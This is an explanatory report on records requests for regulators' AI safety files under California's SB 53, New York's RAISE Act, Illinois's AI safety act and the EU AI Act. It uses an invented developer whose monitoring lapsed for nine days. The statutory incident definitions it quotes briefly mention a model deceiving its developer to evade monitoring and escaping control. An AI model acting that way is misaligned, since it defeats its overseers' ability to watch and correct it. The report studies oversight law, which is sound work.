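# Public Access to AI Safety Documents Held by Regulators

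## What regulators hold and how a records request works

The AI safety documents that governments hold are the reports, risk assessments and test results that developers of advanced AI models give to public authorities, and the files that officials compile while supervising those developers. The public does not see most of them. A member of the public can ask for them by making a records request, which is a demand for a public body's documents under a law that gives a right to them. In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers federal agencies, and the states have their own acts for state bodies. In the European Union, Regulation 1049/2001 gives a right of access to documents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

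All these laws have exemptions, which are legal grounds on which a public body may or must withhold all or part of a record. Most of the laws are decades older than the AI documents people now want to see, and there is little experience of applying them to such documents.

### Documents that reach government

Three US states have AI safety laws that require companies to file reports: *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws share much of their wording. Each applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's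 alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign as a way to comply with the Act.

Incident reports are the most obvious records to request. The state laws require one after a critical safety incident, which they define narrowly as tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Companies have 15 days from discovery to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The official form need only cover the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using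 the model internally.

Someone who obtained a European incident report would probably learn a good deal more than from a state form. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety practices, the code expects signatories to report a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

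The internal-use risk summary is a periodic, confidential summary of a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It can exist even when nothing has gone wrong, and it may cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. All three states call for one every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California's goes to the Office of Emergency Services, New York's to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's to the state's emergency management agency.

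In Europe the central document is the Model Report. Before placing a model on the market, signatories of the code send this report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the most serious risks.

Illinois adds audit reports. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the annual independent audit, which starts in 2028, as the step that takes Illinois further than the other two states. Officials in California and Illinois may also hold reports in which company employees who work on these risks warn of a danger or a breach of the law.

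Test results and investigation files differ from all of these because officials produce much of the material themselves. The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. These include demanding documents, getting access to models for evaluation, and imposing fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 91 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) lets the Commission request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how evaluations and proceedings run. Under it, evaluators can be given every level of access that the company's own employees have. In the United States, federal testing of models has relied on voluntary agreements.

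California's officials may also pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and New York's office may pass on both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Several offices can therefore hold the same report, and more than one access law can apply to it.

### What is already public, and what stays with the company

Nobody needs a records request for the documents that developers must publish. The state laws require a large developer to post its frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and to publish a transparency report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit,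 and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The company keeps the full version, and access laws reach only records that a public body holds. A request therefore cannot obtain a full version that has never left the company's servers, however strong the public interest. Illinois's audits work the same way. The developer publishes a redacted report, sends the state a redacted copy, and keeps the unredacted one for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. A request to the state for an audit report would normally produce what is already on the company's website.

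In Europe, too, the company holds the technical documentation at first. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories draw it up, keep it current, and provide it to the AI Office on request. Once an authority has requested and received an original, a public body holds the document and people can file a records request for it, though that request may still fail.

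### An example: Larkfield's summary

Larkfield is an invented large frontier developer. In spring 2027, when New York's law will be in force, it uses an unreleased model to write and run code for its own research. Its internal-use risk summary for the first quarter is six pages long. On the first page, Larkfield concludes that catastrophic risk from this use is low. On the next two, it explains its reasoning and mentions that its monitoring software failed to record the model's actions for nine days. The last three pages cover how the monitor works, how much computing power the model uses, and where the company thinks its security is weakest.

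Four public bodies have a copy of the summary. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office have theirs because the law requires it. Larkfield voluntarily gave one to a US federal agency that tests its models by agreement, and two of the agency's staff wrote a memo about the nine-day gap. Larkfield plans to release the model in Europe that summer, so it attached the fourth copy to a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. A journalist hears about the gap and asks all four bodies for the summary and anything their staff wrote about it.

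### The steps of a request

The journalist has to describe the record closely enough for staff to find it, which is easy here because the company, quarter and document type are known. Federal agencies sort requests into simple and complex tracks, and this one would probably be complex because it requires consultation. FOIA allows 20 working days for a response, or 30 in unusual circumstances. A requester can ask for expedited processing, and the agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it.

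Staff then search their files. Of the requests that federal agencies closed in fiscal 2025, 29.7% ended at this point because the agency had no such records, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026).

If the search turns up the summary, Larkfield will usually hear about it before the journalist does. US federal agencies notify a company when they may release information it regards as commercially confidential, and invite it to object. The European Commission consults the outside author of a document unless it is already clear whether the document can be released. The public body must still judge any objection. According to the Commission's report *on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), the main procedural issue that the EU's General Court clarified in 2025 was how the Commission assesses such objections. In the United States,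 a company whose objection is rejected can file a lawsuit, known as a reverse-FOIA suit, to stop the agency from releasing the record.

Next an official reviews the record against the exemptions, sometimes after asking another agency for its view. The official then redacts the exempt parts and releases the rest, which lawyers call segregable information. Illinois's general records statute, as reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning regulation*, allows a public body to redact exempt information and requires it to make the remainder available. Larkfield's first page might be released after such a review even if the description of the monitor was withheld. But redaction helps only when an exemption applies to particular information, because an exemption for a whole class of documents may leave nothing to release.

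Regulators give a reason when they refuse all or part of a request. The journalist can appeal a federal agency's refusal within the agency. If the Commission refuses, the journalist can send it a confirmatory application, which a central unit in its Secretariat-General reviews independently of the department that refused. The journalist can also seek help without suing. The Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, offers mediation and handled 6,061 cases in fiscal 2025 (OGIS, 2026). The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about the Commission.

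A requester's last resort is to go to court. In the United States, a federal judge can order an agency to release a record, and the agency has to justify what it withheld, often with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. A requester can also sue if the agency hasn't responded by the deadline. In the EU, the General Court in Luxembourg can annul a refusal by the Commission, which then has to decide again.

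### Grounds for refusal

Four grounds come up again and again with safety documents.

A statutory exemption covers a specific class of records and is part of the law that requires companies to submit them. To apply the exemption, an official only has to check that the record belongs to that class. All three state AI laws have such an exemption, and each exemption covers incident reports and reports on internal-use risk.

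Confidential business information means trade secrets and other commercial information that a company keeps private and that disclosure laws protect. The protection depends on what a document contains, and the company usually explains why releasing it would cause harm.

The security exemption covers classified material and, in many laws, details that would help someone carry out an attack. Larkfield's description of its own weak points is a clear example of such details.

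The exemption for internal deliberation protects the advice and drafts that officials write before a decision. In the example, it applies much more to the staff memo than to the company's summary.

An exemption normally permits an office to withhold a record but doesn't forbid it to release one. Illinois's statute, for example, lets the public body "elect" to redact, so officials could in principle release an exempt record after a serious accident if no other law prevented it. A confidentiality duty removes that choice. *Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of what it obtains, in order to protect trade secrets and source code, among other things. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code applies that article to whatever signatories send in. The distinction between exemptions and confidentiality duties also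 decides many reverse-FOIA suits, in which a company tries to block release. Since the Supreme Court's 1979 ruling in *Chrysler v. Brown*, showing that a FOIA exemption applies is not enough, and the company needs some other law that restricts the agency.

### Delay and refusal in figures

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, a record and 13.7% more than the year before. They also closed a record number, about 1.64 million, but the backlog of requests past the legal deadline still grew by 27% to 339,671. Simple requests took 49 days on average, and about a quarter of complex ones took more than 100 days. The backlog of appeals grew faster, more than doubling to 11,652, according to the Department of Justice.

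Staffing explains part of this. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that the number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 large agencies fell by 16% in a year. Some offices are also much slower than average. Simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*. In the same piece, a lawyer who has litigated for news outlets writes that many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. Old requests can also lapse. In August 2025 the Energy Department told people who had filed before October 2024 to confirm by email that they were still interested, and sought to close the requests of those who didn't, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

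The Commission handles far fewer requests, with 6,434 initial applications and 697 confirmatory ones in 2025. The department that contains the AI Office received 5.6% of the initial applications, or roughly 360.

| | US federal agencies, fiscal 2025 | European Commission, 2025 (initial stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 18.9% | 28.5% |
| Partial release | 74.8% | 48.7% |
| Full refusal | 6.3% | 22.8% |
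| Share of grounds cited: personal privacy | 61.1% | 54.6% |
| Confidential business information | 0.7% | 13.9% |
| Internal deliberation | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| National or public security, defense | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Secrecy under another statute | 7.1% | no separate category |

The columns are not directly comparable. The American release rates are based on requests, excluding the half that agencies closed for procedural reasons or because there were no records, while the Commission's are based on documents. In both sets of figures, a "partial release" can mean anything from a report with one name removed to a page almost entirely blacked out.

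Asking the European Commission to reconsider its first answer seems worthwhile. It fully or partly revised that answer for about two-thirds of the documents at this second, "confirmatory" stage, although people who persist presumably have better cases than those who drop out. The exception protecting inspections, investigations and audits also rises from 8.0% of the exceptions cited at the first stage to 21.5% at the confirmatory stage. This exception is the most likely to matter for an AI Office investigation file.

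The totals are a poor guide to whether Larkfield's summary would be released. The Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of federal requests, and most refusals on both sides of the Atlantic concern personal data, which hardly matters in a six-page risk assessment. The journalist has reason to expect a long wait, but can't tell from these figures whether any of the four offices would have to release its copy, or even the passage about the nine-day gap, or whether the answer depends on which office receives the request.

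## California's AI safety law and its public records exemption

California's AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, exempts three kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act, which gives people a right to documents that state and local agencies hold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and the exemption is now section 22757.13(f) of the Business and Professions Code. It covers reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their own AI models, and reports from "covered employees", the company staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents.

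Cal OES can withhold an entire record in one of these classes, including the harmless parts. A requester can't overcome the exemption by showing that the public badly needs the information.

### Who else can receive the reports

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and covered employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. These risks don't automatically prevent sharing, but officials have no matching duty to consider what the recipients could do with the information.

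Internal-use risk summaries are not on the list of documents that officials may share. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know the information". The law that requires these summaries gives the Legislature no express right to see them.

SB 53's exemption applies only to California's Public Records Act. If Cal OES sends an incident report to a federal agency, FOIA governs that copy, and the agency needs a FOIA exemption to withhold it. The Legislature is also covered by a separate open records law. Another state agency could probably still rely on SB 53, because the exemption covers the report whichever agency holds it.

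Cal OES could arguably choose to publish an incident report after a disaster, because an exemption doesn't usually forbid release. The developer would answer that the statute lists the permitted recipients and the public isn't one of them. The need-to-know rule would make voluntary release of an internal-use summary much harder to defend.

### How the exemption grew

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The digests of its early versions, collected on CalMatters' bill-tracking page *SB 53* (2025), show no public records exemption. The Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), before the bill contained any reporting system for AI companies.

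Amendments on July 8 added incident reports, which would go to the Attorney General. They also required large developers to publish on their own websites their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The bill still did not include a public records exemption.

The exemption arrived about a week later in a package of committee amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, pointed out that only the Attorney General would have access to incident reports, so other decision-makers might overlook serious risks. To address this, the amendments let the Attorney General share the reports and required an anonymized annual summary. They also exempted incident reports, employee reports and summaries of the independent audits that the bill then required from public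 records disclosure. The committee explained the sharing and the summaries in some detail, but it justified the exemption in one sentence of draft findings, which warned that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

The public would still have seen the internal-use assessments at this point. The committee thought it particularly important to publish them because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, and it wanted experts and the public to be able to prepare.

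Under the September 5 amendments, developers would send Cal OES confidential summaries of the assessments instead of publishing them, and the exemption would expand to cover the summaries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a second hearing on September 11, lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee again argued that the most serious risks may come before release, but it now used this argument to support confidential filing rather than publication, as it had in July.

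| Version of the bill | Incident reports | Internal-use assessments | Auditors' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | To the Attorney General, no exemption | Published with redactions | None required |
| July committee amendments | To the Attorney General, exempt | Published with redactions | To the Attorney General, exempt |
| September 5, later enacted | To Cal OES, exempt | Summaries to Cal OES, exempt | None required |

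The recorded objections came from business groups, which wanted companies to disclose less. In July the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that even describing a redaction could expose a company's strategy or weaknesses. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting its camera locations online. By September the business groups were worried about what Cal OES would do with the summaries. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, reproduces a letter in which three groups called quarterly filing unnecessary and said that without "ironclad safeguards" criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information.

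The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight opponents of the bill on September 9, all of them business organizations. News organizations and open-government groups had little time to object, so their absence from the list doesn't mean they approved. The Assembly voted 45–7 for the bill on September 12, a week after the final amendments, and the committee had warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

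The trade groups' own evidence doesn't support an exemption this broad. They quoted the expert working group on frontier AI that Newsom convened, which advised that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but that specific vulnerabilities need more care. That advice is a good reason to redact a report, but a weaker reason to withhold all of it.

### The constitutional findings

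California's constitution requires the Legislature to adopt findings with any statute that limits access to public records, demonstrating the interest that the limit protects and the need to protect it. For SB 53, the Legislature found, in a single sentence, that publishing details from the three kinds of report could endanger people or make it harder to deal with an incident.

The Legislature's findings are weak support for withholding whole reports. Agencies normally redact sensitive information, but in its findings the Legislature didn't explain why redaction wouldn't be enough here or mention trade secrets, which SB 53 protects elsewhere. Still, a lawsuit to strike down the exemption on this ground would probably be difficult, because the Legislature did make findings and named a recognizable interest.

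The same part of the constitution also requires courts to read a statute narrowly if it limits the public's right of access, a rule likely to be more useful to requesters. A record that doesn't clearly belong to one of SB 53's three classes therefore falls under the ordinary rules of the Public Records Act.

### Records that the exemption doesn't clearly cover

Under those ordinary rules, an agency that wants to withhold a record must show either that an express exemption applies or that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The second option is the Act's balancing test, in section 7922.000 of the Government Code. The agency has the burden of proof, and a close call favors release. The balancing test can only justify withholding, so requesters can't use it to obtain a record covered by an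 express exemption, such as an incident report that SB 53 exempts.

Section 7923.600 of the California Public Records Act exempts records of complaints to the Attorney General or Cal OES, investigations by those agencies, and their intelligence information and security procedures. Another exemption covers some drafts and internal memos that the agency doesn't ordinarily keep. The Act also recognizes privileges in other laws, which is how it usually protects trade secrets and lawyers' advice. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release any information that can be separated from the exempt part.

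An email between Cal OES and a developer is probably part of an incident report if it delivers or amends the report, but not if an official is only asking when the company will answer a question. Emails that discuss a report's contents are harder to classify. Cal OES would argue that releasing them would defeat the exemption. A court might well agree about passages that repeat the report, but it should be less willing to agree about the rest of the exchange.

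A large developer that sets its own schedule for internal-use summaries must notify Cal OES in writing, and that notice looks especially easy to request. It contains a schedule and no risk assessment, so the exemption doesn't seem to cover it. Disclosing that a company files every six months seems unlikely to cause harm.

Records of late or missing reports may be the most valuable, because they show whether companies obey the law. A reminder to a company that has filed nothing can't be a "report" under SB 53, since the company never made one, and a log of filings isn't a report either. The result of the balancing test would probably depend on the type of log. Every large developer that assesses internal-use risk has to file summaries, so a list of the dates they were filed reveals little beyond compliance. A log of incident reports would reveal which companies had incidents, and Cal OES could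 argue that this undermines the anonymity of the annual summaries. If officials are considering a penalty, they could also invoke the exemption for investigations.

Public access to staff analyses is harder to predict. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, so it will presumably produce notes and memos. In *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001), the California Supreme Court limited the investigations exemption to inquiries into whether someone has broken or may break the law. A memo about a missed deadline could qualify, but one about how a model escaped control might not. The office could still try to withhold the second memo by calling it intelligence information, or by arguing under the balancing test that staff need to give candid advice. If it released a memo, it could redact whatever came from the report itself, which might leave only the staff's general conclusions.

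The Attorney General's enforcement files are well protected from disclosure. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a developer fails to report an incident. Records of the investigation behind such a suit fall under the express exemption, even after the investigation ends. Court filings are normally public, however, so the public may first learn from a complaint that a particular company failed to report.

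Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES through the mechanism that section 22757.13 creates, so the exemption probably covers their reports as well as the companies'. A requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover a report about an event that falls short of the definition of a critical safety incident. The office could then rely on the Public Records Act's exemption for complaints made to it. SB 53 doesn't stop people from publishing their own reports.

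Two other kinds of report also fall outside the exact words of the exemption:

- If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. That could be a local police department, and the exemption for incident reports names only those submitted to Cal OES. The police would have to rely on the ordinary grounds, which give their investigations strong protection.
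- SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. Its definition of a critical safety incident, however, refers only to frontier models. A court would have to decide whether these voluntary reports are exempt.

### The annual summaries

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both annual reports go to the Legislature and the Governor. SB 53 doesn't expressly require anyone to post them online, though the committee described them as public. They aren't among the exempt records, so a person could request them.

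The law sets almost no minimum content for either report. It doesn't require the number of incidents, their type or severity, how long companies took to report them, or what the state did in response. Neither report may include information that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

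There may be very few incident reports to aggregate. The July version of the bill counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights as an incident. The committee's amendments that month would have also counted the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, which could have produced a steady supply of reports. The enacted definition omits those thresholds and counts unauthorized access to the weights only if it leads to death or injury.

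Suppose Cal OES reviews three incidents in 2027. The law defines four types of incident, and the form records whether each one involved internal use, which gives eight possible combinations. A table of three incidents across eight combinations would mostly describe single events, so readers who had seen news coverage of an accident could match its entry to a company. To keep the incidents anonymous, Cal OES might have to merge the categories until it published little more than the total.

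A report of zero incidents would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing happened, that companies failed to report what happened, or that only members of the public filed reports and staff chose not to review them. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review reports from the public.

The September amendments ended public access to the internal-use assessments, and no annual summary covers them. Cal OES doesn't have to tell the public how many it received, which companies sent them, or whether any company found a serious risk.

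The first annual reports were not yet due in early December 2026, and web searches turned up no incident counts for the year. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's web page for the reporting system, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can "confidentially submit" reports. The page gives no figures and doesn't reproduce the form, but a blank form isn't an exempt report, so someone could request it. The page's promise of confidentiality goes further than SB 53, which uses that word only for the companies' internal-use summaries. An agency can't create an exemption by promising confidentiality, although the statutory exemption probably protects most of these reports anyway.

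### Larkfield's summary in California

Larkfield, the invented developer, sends Cal OES its six-page summary in spring 2027. When the journalist requests it, the office can withhold all of it, even if the nine days without monitoring are a matter of public concern. The exemption covers page one, where the company concludes that the risk is low, as well as the pages on its security weaknesses.

Under the July 2025 version of the bill, Larkfield would have had to publish its assessment, so the journalist might not have needed to ask for it. Larkfield could have redacted how the monitor works and where its security is weakest, but it would have found it harder to justify removing the assessment's overall conclusion or the fact that monitoring had failed.

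The gap won't appear in the annual report on incidents either. It wasn't a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the software failed without any deception by the model. A covered employee's complaint to the Attorney General about it would be exempt, and would at most add to the anonymous totals in the Attorney General's annual report.

The journalist would do better to request other specific records: Larkfield's notice of its filing schedule, a record of the date Cal OES received the summary, and any reminders or later correspondence. If an official emailed the company to ask about the missing nine days, the office would probably release the names and date but black out the details, arguing that they came from an exempt document. The journalist could challenge those redactions in court, citing the state constitution's rule that limits on access be read narrowly.

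## New York and Illinois: similar laws with different records

New York and Illinois, like California, exempt incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from disclosure, so a request for either is unlikely to go better there than in California. But both states will also collect statements of who owns the large developers, and Illinois will receive redacted copies of independent audit reports. Neither kind of document is exempt as a class.

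### How New York's exemption arrived

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the bill sponsor's statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). The version she signed, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), required large developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. It contained no exemption from the Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), the state's general public records statute, so officials would have had to judge requests for the reports under FOIL's ordinary exemptions.

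There would probably have been more reports to request, too. The 2025 definition of a safety incident included theft of a model's weights, unauthorized use of a model and the critical failure of a technical control. These events counted if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The nine days when Larkfield's monitoring software recorded nothing might have qualified. The state could also have asked to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. If officials had kept a copy, people could have requested it, and the company would have had to defend its trade secrets under FOIL.

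When Hochul signed the bill, she had already agreed with the Legislature to change it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which replaced the whole article with one modeled on California's law. The same amendments created New York's internal-use risk summary and exempted it, along with incident reports.

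The 2025 text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. By a simple count, that was March 19, eight days before Hochul signed the amendments, so on paper New York seems to have had an incident-reporting law without an exemption for about a week. The exemption now covers reports submitted to the new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS). Read literally, it wouldn't cover a report that reached the Attorney General in that week, if any company sent one.

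### The wording of the exemption

In the New York State Senate's amended text, section 1422(6) of the General Business Law exempts from FOIL "a report of a critical safety incident submitted to the office" and "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use".

The second half of the clause appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to internal-use reports made under section 1421, which covers what companies must publish, but companies send their summaries under section 1422. The error probably came from copying California's exemption, which refers to section 22757.12. That section contains both the publication duties and the duty to send the summaries. New York moved the second duty to another section and seems not to have updated the reference. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary of the law, repeats the reference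 to section 1421.

The journalist asking for Larkfield's summary could argue that New York courts read FOIL exemptions narrowly, so this exemption doesn't cover summaries filed under section 1422. The argument would probably fail, because no other document fits the description in the clause and the same act requires the office to let companies submit the summaries confidentially. It is still stronger than any argument the journalist could make in California.

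New York's exemption also covers copies of a report held by other state offices, including the Attorney General's, to which DFS must consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries. Like California's, it doesn't cover a federal agency's copy.

From January 1, 2028, the DFS office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The report must also include any other information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. This lets officials describe, in general terms, what they learn from the internal-use summaries, which California's annual incident report doesn't have to cover. The limits on sensitive content are the same as in California.

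### New York records outside the exemption

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so, unlike California's law, it doesn't exempt company employees' reports from public disclosure. If an engineer wrote to DFS that Larkfield was ignoring its own safety framework, the letter would be an ordinary record under FOIL, unless it reported a critical safety incident through the channel the act provides for members of the public.

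Section 1429 lets the DFS office consider requiring additional information from companies, including follow-up information after an incident and copies of their safety frameworks. The exemption names only incident reports submitted under section 1422, so a root-cause analysis filed later under a new rule might fall outside it, although DFS could call the analysis part of the original report.

The clearest example is the ownership disclosure statement. A large frontier developer must have a current one on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must list the company's names, its principal address and its offices in the state. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so many of those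 lists will be empty. Companies renew the statements every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or other material information changes.

FOIL's main protection for business information is section 87(2)(d) of the Public Officers Law. It covers trade secrets, and separately covers other commercial information whose release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company. The agency or the company must prove that the exemption applies.

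The leading decision is *Matter of Markowitz v Serio* (2008), in which the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled on records held by the Insurance Department, since merged into DFS. Marty Markowitz, Brooklyn's borough president, was concerned that car insurers were refusing customers because of where they lived, and asked how many policies each insurer had in each zip code. The department refused to release the figures until they were six years old. The insurers argued that competitors could use newer figures to exploit their weak areas. The court ordered release because the insurers had not offered "specific, persuasive evidence" of competitive injury. One judge agreed with the result for a different reason, but thought the insurers' 19 pages of factual submissions had shown that injury.

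Companies sometimes win. In *Verizon New York Inc. v New York State Public Service Commission* (2025), the New York Appellate Division blocked the release of information about Verizon's lead-sheathed cables. The state had demanded an inventory of the cables after the Wall Street Journal described such cables as a hidden source of contamination, and a Journal reporter asked for a copy. The commission planned to release the amounts of cable but not the locations, and Verizon sued. A Verizon director swore that several people had spent two months compiling the inventory, that competitors couldn't reproduce it, and that they could use it to disparage Verizon's network, as one had done before. The court considered the information's commercial value and the cost of getting it elsewhere, but did not weigh the health risk against them. The Appellate Division also upheld the Insurance Department's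 refusal to release information from MBIA, a bond insurer, in *Matter of Aurelius Capital Mgt., LP v Dinallo*.

A private AI developer could use part of Verizon's argument, because outsiders may find it hard to compile a full list of its owners. It would have more trouble explaining what a competitor could do with the list. The act requires the names of large investors, but not the size of each stake or the price anyone paid. The developer would have its strongest case for secrecy if an updated statement named a new investor before the deal was public, but that case would last only until the deal was announced.

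The act also requires DFS to publish a list of the companies that have filed statements, without the contact details of the people who answer the state's questions. Legislators evidently thought about what to hold back, and they mentioned only those details. This supports releasing the owners' names, but only modestly, because a list of companies wouldn't name their owners anyway. DFS should probably have to release the names unless a company produces evidence as specific as Verizon's. The statements would show who has a large stake in a developer, but they contain nothing about how its models behave.

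### Illinois's five exempt classes

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act began as Senate Bill 315. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Section 15(f) of the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text lists five classes of exempt records. The act also adds a matching item, (vvv), to section 7.5 of the state's Freedom of Information Act, the section that lists exemptions found in other statutes.

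An earlier Illinois bill, SB 3312, would also have amended section 7.5, but it exempted only incident reports and internal-use assessments, and it had no audit provisions. Its text followed California's so closely that one clause still mentioned incident reporting "to the State of California".

Under the enacted law, the exemptions apply to records at the emergency management agency and the Attorney General's office as follows:

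- **Incident reports** go to both offices, and are exempt at both.
- **Internal-use risk summaries** go to the emergency management agency. The exemption isn't limited to that agency, so it should also cover any copy that reaches the Attorney General.
- **Unredacted audit reports** are exempt if either office has one.
- **Auditors' working papers**, including their notes, are also exempt if either office has them.
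- **Reports from covered employees** may go to either office. The law exempts those "made under Section 30", but section 30 concerns the act's relationship to other laws. The whistleblower rules are in section 20.

A requester could argue that the last exemption covers nothing, because nobody can make an employee report under section 30. But a court would probably correct the reference rather than conclude that legislators wrote an exemption with no effect.

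Illinois requires much the same ownership information as New York, starting on January 1, 2027, but companies must renew their statements every year. The Illinois General Assembly's second floor amendment to SB 315 contained both the ownership statement requirement and a list of five classes of information exempt from disclosure. Because legislators wrote such a detailed list and left ownership statements off it, the emergency management agency would need one of the general exemptions to withhold them. If one state releases the names of a company's owners, the company will also find it harder to argue in the other state that the names are confidential.

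The list also omits the notices in which companies set their own schedules for internal-use summaries, which go to both offices in writing, and the declarations that companies file if they choose to follow an approved federal standard instead of the Illinois act. Those declarations could matter a good deal because Illinois has no equivalent to New York's rule that a company taking this route must send DFS a copy of each incident report it files with federal authorities. The Illinois offices might therefore receive no incident reports from that company.

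### Illinois's audit reports

The annual audits that start in 2028 check compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false or misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company filed every required incident report.

The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

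Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version with a high-level summary and send the redacted version to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. No statutory exemption covers the state's copy. Requesting it could be useful even though the report is online, because the act doesn't specify how long the company must keep it there. The state's copy would also show whether the company had changed the published text.

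A request for the unredacted report would almost certainly fail. The state will not normally have it, because the company can redact the version it shows officials on the same grounds as the version it publishes. If an official did obtain an unredacted copy, perhaps during a lawsuit, the exemption would cover it.

The Illinois General Assembly's first floor amendment would have given state officials much more access. Both offices could have seen the audit report on request, with only the redactions that federal law required, and there was no separate exemption for unredacted audit reports. The second amendment reduced the state's access and added that exemption. As a result, the Attorney General, who is the only official who can sue a company for publishing a defective report, has no right under the audit rules to see what the company removed.

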